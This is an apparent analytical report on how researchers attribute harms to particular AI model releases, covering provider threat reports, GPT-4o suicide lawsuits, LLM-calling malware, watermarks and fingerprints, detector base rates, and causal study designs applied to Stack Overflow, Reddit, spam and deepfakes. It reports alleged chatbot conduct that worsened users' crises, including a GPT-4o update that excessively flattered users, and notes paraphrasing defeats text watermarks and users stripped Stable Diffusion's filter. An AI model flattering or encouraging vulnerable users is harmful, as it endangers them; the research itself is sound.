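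OpenAI also compared social media posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. This is good evidence that AI-written text doesn't guarantee an audience, but it doesn't show whether the operation could have written as many posts without AI.

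A model can also contribute to a harm without its developer being liable. If the fake invoices in the earlier example came from an open-weight model on the fraudster's computer, the bookkeeper's employer might prove that the model helped and still have no case against the company that trained it.

### Provider logs

A host's logs are usually the best evidence of use. To connect the logs to a harm, investigators look for the logged material outside the company. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, links a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, to social media posts in which supposed Americans opposed new data centres.

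Logs are much weaker evidence of how much harm followed. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and ran a chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. They also had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much money they could take from each victim. OpenAI judged that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed, and it couldn't verify their figures.

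In its account of the scam, OpenAI mentions "our models" without saying which ones. The company presumably knows, but outsiders can't link the scam to a particular release. Publishing the model version with each case would take little effort and make these reports far more useful for research on releases.

A single host also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use several companies' models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator, so ChatGPT's logs would contain the prompts but not the videos.

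The security expert Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that within a year offenders would run models on their own machines, where no provider could see what they did. This has partly come true. The Chinese operation that OpenAI described in February 2026 used locally run models, but companies that host models were still finding plenty of misuse on their own services that summer.

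### Chat records and the GPT-4o lawsuits

Lawsuits can make public whole conversations that a company would otherwise keep private. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), suicide came up 213 times in Raine's messages to ChatGPT and 1,275 times in the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

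The figures count mentions, so they can't distinguish encouragement from an offer of help. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also argued that the full chat history showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", because Raine had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Both sides' figures could be accurate. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, since a chatbot could make an existing risk worse.

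Each side also chooses what to quote. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Some of the lawsuits make claims about a particular model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. This allegation identifies a model family but not a version, and the version can matter. Two weeks after Raine died on 11 April 2025, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. That update can't have contributed to his death, although an earlier version of GPT-4o could have.

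In February 2026 a California judge brought together twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Shamblin's case. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the twelve cases as lawsuits arising from GPT-4o.

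*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by December. The newest plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). Some of the conversations in the lawsuit took place more than seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5, so an analyst who attributed all 33 cases to GPT-4o could be blaming the wrong model for some of them.

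The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of the number of harms. On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI separately, and five private complaints arrived the same week. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. One event can lead to more than one case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a judge let a federal lawsuit proceed alongside a state lawsuit with some of the same key facts.

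Courts have said little about causation so far. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on it. Product liability law can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but plaintiffs must first show that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and courts have usually treated software as one. When Mondaq, a legal news site, reviewed the Raine case, the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation. A similar lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI settled before the court reached those questions.

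A settlement or a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would leave the factual question open, so researchers may learn more from the chat records than from the verdicts. Courts can also give access to these records to people who never had an account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The judge gave OpenAI until 17 April 2026 to hand his chat logs to her lawyers. Victims of anonymous scams usually can't get records this way because they don't know which company to sue.

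### Keys and prompts left in malicious software

Some malicious programs send requests to a language model while they run. They generally need the model's name, a prompt and, for a hosted service, an access key that identifies an account. Researchers who obtain a copy of the program can often read all three. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a program that sent prompts through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

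Few other kinds of evidence identify a model so precisely. A key is less reliable evidence of who was responsible, because criminals can steal keys, and a stolen key leads to its owner, who is another victim. The code shows which model the program was set up to use, but not whether the model's answers helped the attack.

Most AI assistance leaves no such trace. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write a program, the result is ordinary code with no key or prompt in it. OpenAI found one such case through its users' activity, when code that some of them were developing with its models resembled malware that security companies already knew as GOVERSHELL or HealthKick. The same users were looking into automating their phishing with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they had gone ahead or which model they had used.

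### Watermarks and signed metadata

A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds to a model's output, which software can detect but people don't notice. Google's SynthID watermarks images, video, audio and text from Google's models. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a fake photograph of the arrest spread online. WIRED journalists asked Google's Gemini to check it, and Gemini found a SynthID watermark. This showed that someone had used a Google tool to make or edit the picture, but not who they were or which version of the tool they had used.

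Text is harder to watermark reliably because people can reword it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for language models that use only some of their components for each token. After another model paraphrased the watermarked text, the detector caught 34.9% of the output from OLMoE and 57.0% of the output from a DeepSeek model. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked text paraphrased the same way. A positive result is therefore fairly strong evidence that a watermarked model wrote the text, but a negative result is only weak evidence that it didn't.

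Testing a method on paraphrased AI texts but unparaphrased human ones can also make it look better than it is. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) examines a method that attributes text using a model's internal signals. The method lost accuracy when the researchers paraphrased the human texts as well as the AI ones. This suggests that an AI paraphrase can make a person's writing look like a model's, which is a serious problem if someone is accused on the basis of the result. An older watermark in the same study was largely unaffected.

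Content Credentials, by contrast, is a standard for signed metadata. A tool that follows it attaches a record to a file describing how the tool made or edited that file. Software can use the record's cryptographic signature to check who issued the record and whether anybody has altered it since. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the voice company ElevenLabs support the standard, but Booth reported in January 2026 that Midjourney did not.

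Content Credentials can be very specific about an image's origin, but websites often discard this metadata when people upload files. An image without it could be a real photograph, a Midjourney image or an OpenAI image that lost its metadata. An investigator who relied on metadata alone would therefore trace some fake images to OpenAI but none to Midjourney.

### Statistical fingerprints

Models also leave unintended traces in what they write. ChatGPT and Claude, for instance, favour different words and lay out their answers differently. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots the same prompts, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each to tell them apart, and tested it on new answers.

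| Test | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots, original answers | 97.1% | 20% |
| The same, after translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 20% |
| The same, after paraphrasing | 91.4% | 20% |
| The same, after summarising | 58.1% | 20% |
| Four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model | 59.8% | 25% |

Much of the classifier's accuracy comes from word choice. It still identified the model behind 88.9% of the answers when the words were shuffled and the punctuation was removed. It identified 73.1% from layout alone, such as headings and bullet points.

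The results on rewritten text are less useful in practice than they look, because the researchers retrained the classifier on rewritten answers each time. An investigator with a suspicious email wouldn't know whether someone had paraphrased it, or with what tool. The figure for Qwen2.5 also shows a limitation for research on releases. ChatGPT and Claude are easy to tell apart, but a release often replaces one model with a close relative, which is much harder to distinguish.

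Fine-tuning can change a fingerprint or transfer it to another model. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A fingerprint may therefore identify the model whose answers a derivative was trained on, rather than the model it was built from.

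The classifier makes a different error when a text comes from a model it wasn't trained on, because it has to choose one of the models it was trained on. When the researchers left Grok out of the training, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. It would also attribute human-written text to one of its chatbots. The five chatbots in the study date from 2024, so an investigator who used the same classifier today would probably blame ChatGPT for many texts it didn't write.

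Image generators leave traces too, such as faint regularities in the pixels. Social networks compress most uploaded pictures, which can weaken these traces. Fine-tuned derivatives are a particular problem for images, because many people who make sexual images use modified versions of a few open-weight models.

### What users say

Sometimes the simplest evidence is a user's own statement. Some of the people behind the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". They had no reason to invent this, so it is more convincing than a boast to a journalist or a boss. The Chinese status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but their author may well have wanted to impress a superior. OpenAI searched the internet for signs of the operations and found activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports.

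Victims are usually honest but may not know which tool was used to harm them. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a woman lost NZ$375,000 over two years to a scammer who posed as the New Zealand actor Martin Henderson, allegedly with AI-generated voice messages. She could describe the messages but couldn't tell which tool had made them. The database lists the case on its page for *Unknown large language model developer*.

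### Why an accurate detector can usually be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the images that a particular model makes and wrongly flags 5% of all other images. A website hosts 10,000 images, and the model made 200 (2%) of them. The detector flags 190 of those 200 and 490 of the other 9,800. Only 190 of the 680 flagged images, or 28%, came from the model.

The detector's error rates stay the same in every row below. Only the model's share of the images changes.

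| Images the model made | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The row for 0% describes the website before the model's release. An investigator who ran the detector only on images from after the release might mistake the false flags for early use of the model. Running it on older images too would reveal the error and provide an estimate of the false-flag rate on that website.

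A low false-flag rate matters more than a high detection rate when the model produced little of the content being checked. The text watermark that detected 34.9% of paraphrased OLMoE output wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of other text. If OLMoE had written 2% of the texts, at least 39% of the watermark's flags would be correct, compared with 28% for the image detector that misses almost nothing.

Other evidence can make the same flag much more convincing. If the police know that a suspect used only two image generators, about equally often, each has a 50% chance of having made a given picture before the detector is run. A flag for one of them raises its chance to 95%. Investigators should therefore use a detector to test a suspicion they already have, not to search a large collection for suspects.

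A detector's known error rates can be used to correct its estimate for a whole collection, even when nobody knows which individual flags are right. The detector flagged 6.8% of the 10,000 images. Subtracting the 5% false-flag rate and dividing by the difference between the 95% detection rate and the false-flag rate gives (6.8 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5) = 2%, the correct share. Studies of vocabulary shifts across many texts use a similar idea.

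The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the detector actually flagged 6% of other images, it would flag about 7.8% of the collection, and an investigator who still assumed 5% would estimate the model's share at 3.1%. An error of one percentage point would inflate the estimate by more than half. Compression or a newly released model could easily cause an error of that size.

### The incidents with no known developer

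Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. The share is almost half in an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, over the whole period it covers. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tools the scammers used. A reader could easily conclude that Meta's AI made the scams when Meta only hosted the posts.

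The missing names make it hard to rank companies. Suppose that out of 100 incident reports, 14 name company A, 4 name company B and 35 name no company. Company A's true total could be anywhere from 14 to 49, and company B's from 4 to 39. Company A is named more than three times as often, but company B could be responsible for more incidents.

The unknown cases are unlikely to be spread evenly across developers. If Anthropic finds an attack in its logs and publishes it, the entry names Anthropic, but the same attack carried out with an open-weight model on the criminals' own computer may well be listed as "unknown". Companies that keep logs, investigate misuse and publish what they find will therefore tend to look worse than companies that don't.

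The same caution applies to the tracker's own ranking. OpenAI accounts for 14% of incidents and Meta for 10%, but only among incidents that name one of the ten most frequently reported developers. The percentages also don't account for how many people use each company's models.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, as long as its disclosure hasn't changed. In the tracker, OpenAI's incidents rose dramatically in 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Some of that increase surely reflects the enormous growth in ChatGPT's use, but it was also the only chatbot most journalists could name. A fairer comparison between companies would take a random sample of incidents, including those with no known developer, and put the same effort into tracing each one. Hosts would have to check their logs for every case, whether or not anyone had already named the host.

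## Testing whether a release caused a change

Even an investigator who knows which model a fraudster used can't observe what would have happened if the developer had never released it. Researchers have to estimate that from a comparison, such as an earlier trend, a similar website or a country where the model wasn't available.

The crudest way to estimate a release's effect is to compare figures from before and after it, assuming that nothing would have changed without it. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The number fell 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391. But the site had been shrinking for years, so some of that drop would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, according to *Large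 language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024).

Better designs replace "nothing would have changed" with a more believable assumption.

| Design | Where the counterfactual comes from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The trend before the release, extended past it | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed it |
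| Difference-in-differences | The change in a comparison group | Without the release, both groups would have changed alike, and the release didn't affect the comparison group |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of comparison groups that matched the affected group before the release | The mix would have kept matching it, and the release didn't affect the groups in the mix |
| Changepoint detection | Nowhere; software only looks for dates when the series shifted | The series is steady between shifts |
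| Natural experiment | A place or period in which a ban, outage or withdrawal removed the model | The timing had nothing to do with the harm, and people couldn't easily get around it |

### Fifteen extra cases, or 17%

Suppose recorded cases of one type of fraud rise from 40 a month before a model's release to 70 a month after it, while cases of a similar fraud that the model can't help with rise from 30 to 45. Difference-in-differences uses the growth in the second fraud to estimate how much the first would have grown without the release.

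| Scale | Growth in the comparison fraud | Expected cases | Actual cases | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 15 more cases | 40 + 15 = 55 | 70 | 15 extra cases |
| Proportional | 50% more cases | 40 × 1.5 = 60 | 70 | 10 extra cases, or 17% |

Both rows are calculated correctly, but they rest on different assumptions. The proportional scale makes more sense if background growth comes from something that multiplies cases, such as a rise in the number of online shoppers. The additive scale is better if, say, a new police unit adds about 15 cases a month to each total.

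Earlier data can help with the choice of scale. If the first fraud had grown from 32 to 40 cases in the previous year and the second from 24 to 30, both would have grown by 25% but by different numbers of cases, which favours the proportional scale. The choice sometimes changes the conclusion. If the comparison fraud had doubled to 60, the additive effect would be zero, while the proportional effect would be a fall of 12.5%.

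Synthetic control can avoid this problem by building a comparison that starts at the same level as the affected fraud. Suppose a third fraud, also unaffected by the model, rose from 50 to 60. The average of the two comparison frauds would be 40 before the release and 52.5 after it, so both scales would give the same effect of 17.5 extra cases, an increase of a third. Real studies weight the comparison series to match the affected one over many earlier months, since a match in one month may be a coincidence. This requires a long record, which new types of harm don't have.

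None of these calculations allows for a change in reporting that affects only one of the frauds. If journalists looked harder for the first fraud after the release, and its reporting share rose from 12% to 14%, that alone would produce the 17%. Better software for detecting AI-written messages could have the same effect. The best comparison is therefore a harm that victims, police and journalists notice through the same channels as the first fraud.

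### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

To estimate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on the site from January 2022 to May 2023 with activity on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They chose Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They also chose two mathematics forums because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time.

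Relative to those sites, Stack Overflow's posts fell by 15% on average over the six months after the release, and by about 25% by the end. One would expect the effect to grow as more programmers tried ChatGPT. Posts tended to fall further for widely used languages, such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway and the comparison sites may have lost posts too.

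The design can't rule out a separate cause that affected only Stack Overflow. The site's long decline is unlikely to explain the drop, because weekly posts fell by about 20,000 in six months, after previously falling by about 7,000 a year.

That study covers only the first six months of a chatbot far weaker than today's. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed Stack Overflow for three years after the release. It used an AI model to sort 54,600 randomly chosen questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The researchers also checked an earlier period, 2019 to 2022, and found no similar shift in the topics of questions.

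Han and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changed at a chosen date. Over three years, the change in trend includes the effects of GPT-4 and every later model that programmers used. The result is therefore better evidence about generative AI as a whole than about the first ChatGPT.

They also conclude that the fall in easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, where models have more training data. The evidence for this is weak, because the change was almost as large in rare topics. After the release, the weekly share of basic questions fell faster by 0.13 percentage points in popular topics and 0.11 in rare ones. Only the first change was statistically significant.

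### Placebo dates on Reddit

Studies of how ChatGPT's release affected Reddit have reached different results. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* compared the months around the release with the same months a year earlier, and found a marked decline on Stack Overflow but none on Reddit. Another study also used the previous year as its comparison, and found that posts in Reddit advice communities fell by about 8%.

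Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities. They compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, so that seasonal changes would cancel out. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The rise could be due to chance, but the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

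The researchers then ran the same test on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. A sound design should find no effect on these placebo dates, and for the advice communities the average was close to zero. For communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, the average placebo result was a fall in posts of about 18%. These communities had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years, so the 18.3% fall after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002) is weak evidence that people were asking a chatbot instead.

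Ibrahim and Zaki argue that such drift is large enough to explain every published estimate, including those for Stack Overflow. Their argument is convincing for studies of Reddit that had no comparison group in the same months, but less so for the main Stack Overflow result, which had one and shows a sudden fall.

A second comparison, using posts from 2024 and 2025, showed a rise of 24% in the advice communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute it to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI summaries in its search results that May. Either could have changed how many people reached Reddit. AI-written posts could also have hidden a fall in human ones, but the researchers' detector suggested that the AI-written share had grown only two or three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Waiting longer after a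 release gives people more time to adopt the model, but it also allows more unrelated events to affect the result.

### Marker words in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide a long and nearly complete record of how people's writing changed after ChatGPT, although using a chatbot to write a paper isn't in itself a harm. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looked for words that had become more common than expected from earlier years. Almost all of these words were related to subject matter during the Covid pandemic, such as "remdesivir", whereas almost all of those in 2024 were related to style, such as "potential".

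Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) developed the method further in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, using 1.2 million papers. For each of 379 marker words, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025. The word "these", for example, was projected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word, and at least 17 of those gained it. If language models were responsible, they must have helped with at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of abstracts.

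Combining many marker words raises this minimum. The researchers estimate that language models helped with 19% of full papers in 2023, 52% in 2024, and 89% in December 2025. One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count. Earlier studies put the 2024 figure at only 12–16%, mainly because they used the gap between a word's actual and expected frequency as their estimate. For "these", that gap was 17 points.

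The method is an interrupted time series. Its weak point is that it extends a straight line three years past ChatGPT's release to predict how scientists would have written without chatbots. Scientists may pick up words that chatbots overuse from reading chatbot prose, which would make the estimate too high, or avoid the most notorious of those words, which would make it too low. Still, the figures broadly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing.

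Individual words are much less reliable. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites research in which several marker words became sharply less common in early 2024, after people learned they were signs of AI, while "significant" kept rising. Authors may have deleted the marker words, or newer models may have used them less, and word counts can't distinguish between the two. Anyone who tracked only one of the declining words would have concluded that AI writing was becoming less common, when it more than doubled that year.

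The right words to track also depend on the field. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that "pivotal" rose above its expected frequency by over ten times as much in AI papers as in medical preprints. "Thus" and "hence" fell below their expected frequency in AI and statistics papers.

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates rise continually from early 2023. This rise is good evidence that language models changed scientific writing, but it is not evidence of which release caused the change.

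### When propagandists and spammers adopt a model

A test built around a release date can miss harm from people who start using the model much later. DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it began rewriting them with a language model. One of that day's articles accidentally included a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 was released in 2020, so the site adopted it about three years later, unless the note named the wrong model.

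*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine. Readers found the site equally credible before and after the switch, and the articles did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

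The site had published much less than usual in the two months before the switch, possibly because its operators were busy preparing for it. Using that baseline would have exaggerated the effect, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before those months. Anticipation can distort tests of model releases in the same way, for example if fraudsters who know a better model is coming postpone a campaign until it arrives.

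The study has no comparison site, and the researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. The operators could have hired more staff, for example, and they did change their sources, from mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT to Fox News and Russian state media. The increase in output was so large that the language model probably caused much of it. The wider range of topics is harder to attribute to the model, since the new sources covered more subjects.

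The best-known figures on spam measure how much of it AI writes. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda ran AI-text detectors on emails that Barracuda had identified as malicious or unwanted. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they measured the false-positive rate on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which they assumed people had written.

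In April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam but only 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports that attackers mostly used AI to correct grammar and kept their old tactics. According to a summary from Columbia University, all three detection methods the team tried showed AI use growing steadily after ChatGPT's release.

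The 51% figure is 20 months old, and the share may well be higher now. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT led to more spam. If spammers sent 100 million emails a day both before and after the release, but used AI to write 51 million of them afterward, the AI-written share would be 51% even though spam hadn't increased. To estimate the effect on harm, researchers would need to know how many emails spammers sent and how many people fell for them.

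### The deepfake break of March 2022

Changepoint detection software searches a whole series for dates when its level shifted, without using the release date, and the investigator then looks for an explanation. PELT, the algorithm that Abraham and colleagues used, divides a series into segments so that each month's value is close to its segment's average, and adds a penalty for every extra segment. A higher penalty gives fewer changepoints. Because PELT assumes a constant level within each segment, it can report a sudden step in a series that rose gradually.

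Abraham and colleagues applied change-point detection to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They first estimated how many incidents to expect each month from the general trend, Google searches for "deepfake", and the GitHub stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They then used PELT, a change-point detection algorithm, to look for shifts in the difference between actual and expected incidents.

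Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise from March 2022, which they attribute to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. The releases cannot have caused the rise, because both came after it began. Roop's repository dates from late May 2023, 14 months later, and Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion* page lists that tool's repository as created on 17 August 2023, 17 months later. In an appendix to the same paper, Abraham and colleagues describe Roop as the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion".

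The method would also tend to hide the effect of such tools. When a popular tool comes out, its stars raise the expected number of incidents, which narrows the gap between actual and expected incidents. An investigator who wants to find out whether Roop led to more deepfakes shouldn't first subtract the increase that Roop's popularity predicts.

The date of the break depends on the settings too.

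| Analysis | Start of the main rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis (stars lose half their weight in 24 months) | March 2022 |
| Check with 6 or 12 months instead | February 2022 |
| Check with 24 months | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty, which gives five segments | January 2023 |

The September 2021 result is puzzling, because that check appears to use the same star weighting and penalty as the main analysis. Part of the problem is that, going by the monthly averages, only about 14 of the 296 incidents date from before March 2022, so a few extra cases could easily move the break. Recorded deepfakes clearly rose, from less than one a month to 6.5, but the data don't show exactly when, though all four break dates are before Roop's release.

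If the rise did begin in March 2022, a fake video from that month may have caused it. In the video, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It received worldwide coverage and could have prompted journalists to look for more deepfakes. That would have increased the reporting share, but a single video is unlikely to have kept it high for three and a half years.

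A slower change in how people recorded deepfakes seems at least as plausible. Incidents from before 2019 often took years to reach the database, but the median delay for incidents after 2021 was one day. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the record probably misses many early cases, which would make the later rise look steeper. Older tools, such as DeepFaceLab, may also have been spreading. If January 2023 is the better date, image generators become a more likely cause, since Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022.

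Abraham and colleagues also tested 22 laws, policies and other measures by comparing the three months before each one with the three months after. After TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, the adjusted level of deepfake incidents fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002). They conclude that early action by platforms reduced the risk.

This is weak evidence that the policy caused the fall. The database recorded about one deepfake every three or four months at the time, so the result rests on perhaps one or two incidents. The paper's changepoints put the fall in July, before the policy took effect. The same test finds a rise of 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a contest to improve deepfake detection in December 2019. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes, but the rise could equally be noise, and so could the TikTok result.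 Comparing deepfakes on TikTok with those on other platforms in the same months would be a much better test.

### Bans, outages and withdrawals

Taking a model away can show its effects more clearly than releasing one, because few other things are likely to change on the same day. Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in spring 2023. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes a study that compared Italian programmers with those in France and Austria, where ChatGPT stayed available. The Italians became less likely to release new software on any given day.

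The same design could test whether phishing in Italian fell during the ban. It would probably underestimate ChatGPT's effect, because anyone could bypass the block with a virtual private network, and criminals are presumably more willing than most people to do so.

Outages are shorter but more frequent. If a hosted chatbot fails for three hours and the number of new scam messages drops until it recovers, scammers were probably using it to write them. This test needs hourly data, which email filters can provide but incident databases can't. Outages are not entirely random, though. A service may fail because unusually many people are using it, so the hours just before an outage can be a poor baseline.

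Changepoint detection worked well for the suspension of Cruise's self-driving cars in October 2023. The PELT algorithm detected a break within three months of the suspension in California's mandatory crash reports for Cruise, but none around that date in the news-based record of self-driving incidents. Cruise was an easy case, though, because the company could stop all its driverless cars at once, while nobody can stop all use of an open-weight model that way.

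Even with a hosted model, users can often switch to a rival during an outage. If the number of scams doesn't change while a chatbot is down, the chatbot may have been useless to the scammers, or they may have switched to another one. In either case, removing that chatbot for a few hours prevented little harm.

### Separating one release from another

ChatGPT's release was unusually easy to study because no similar product was in wide use and serious rivals took months to appear. Companies now release models so often that researchers can rarely separate the effects of two models by timing alone.

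The effects of two releases are easier to separate if the models differ in a way that matters for the harm. If only one can clone voices, its release should increase voice scams but not text scams. If one isn't available in Brazil, fraud should grow more slowly there. An investigator can also check whether the harm rose most among the groups that switched to the new model fastest. When no such difference exists, estimating the combined effect of both releases is more honest.

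A host could get better evidence of whether a release caused a change by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users for the first month. Both halves would see the same news and have access to the same rival models, so a difference in harmful conversations too large to be chance would be due to the new version. The experiment would still miss most harm to people who don't use the product, such as a bookkeeper who pays a fake invoice.

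## Sexual image abuse after the release of image and video models

The closest thing to such an experiment for image generators happened by chance in 2022, when two companies released models that could turn a text description into a photorealistic picture. The releases came four months apart and offered very different kinds of access. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces what people then did with the models.

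OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted model. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August with open weights. The model's training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web that included a lot of pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The download came with a filter for sexual images, but users could remove it, and nobody could enforce the licence terms on a private computer.

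Researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making such images. The two models differed in their training data, their safeguards and who held the weights, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

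### From model to recorded harm

The lag between Stable Diffusion's release and the harm has three parts.

| Part of the lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to tool | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Personalisation tools, September 2022 | About a month |
| Tool to community | September 2022 | Groups that shared modified models and techniques, "within months" of the August release | Probably a few months |
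| Community to recorded harm | Probably late 2022 or early 2023 | First hotline counts, from January 2023; heavy traffic to "nudify" services by September 2023 | Anything from a few weeks to a year |

Early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. Personalisation tools then let users train the model to depict a particular person from a few ordinary photographs, so a classmate or a colleague could become a target. September is therefore arguably a better starting date than August for harm to private individuals. Volunteers then built simpler interfaces, and businesses built nudify services, which produce fake nudes for customers with no technical skill.

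The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023, thirteen months after Stable Diffusion came out. The count indicates demand, but not how many images the services produced or which models they used. Some nudify tools existed well before 2022, though they were harder to use or less realistic. The changepoint study dated the rise in recorded deepfakes to March 2022, before either model was available.

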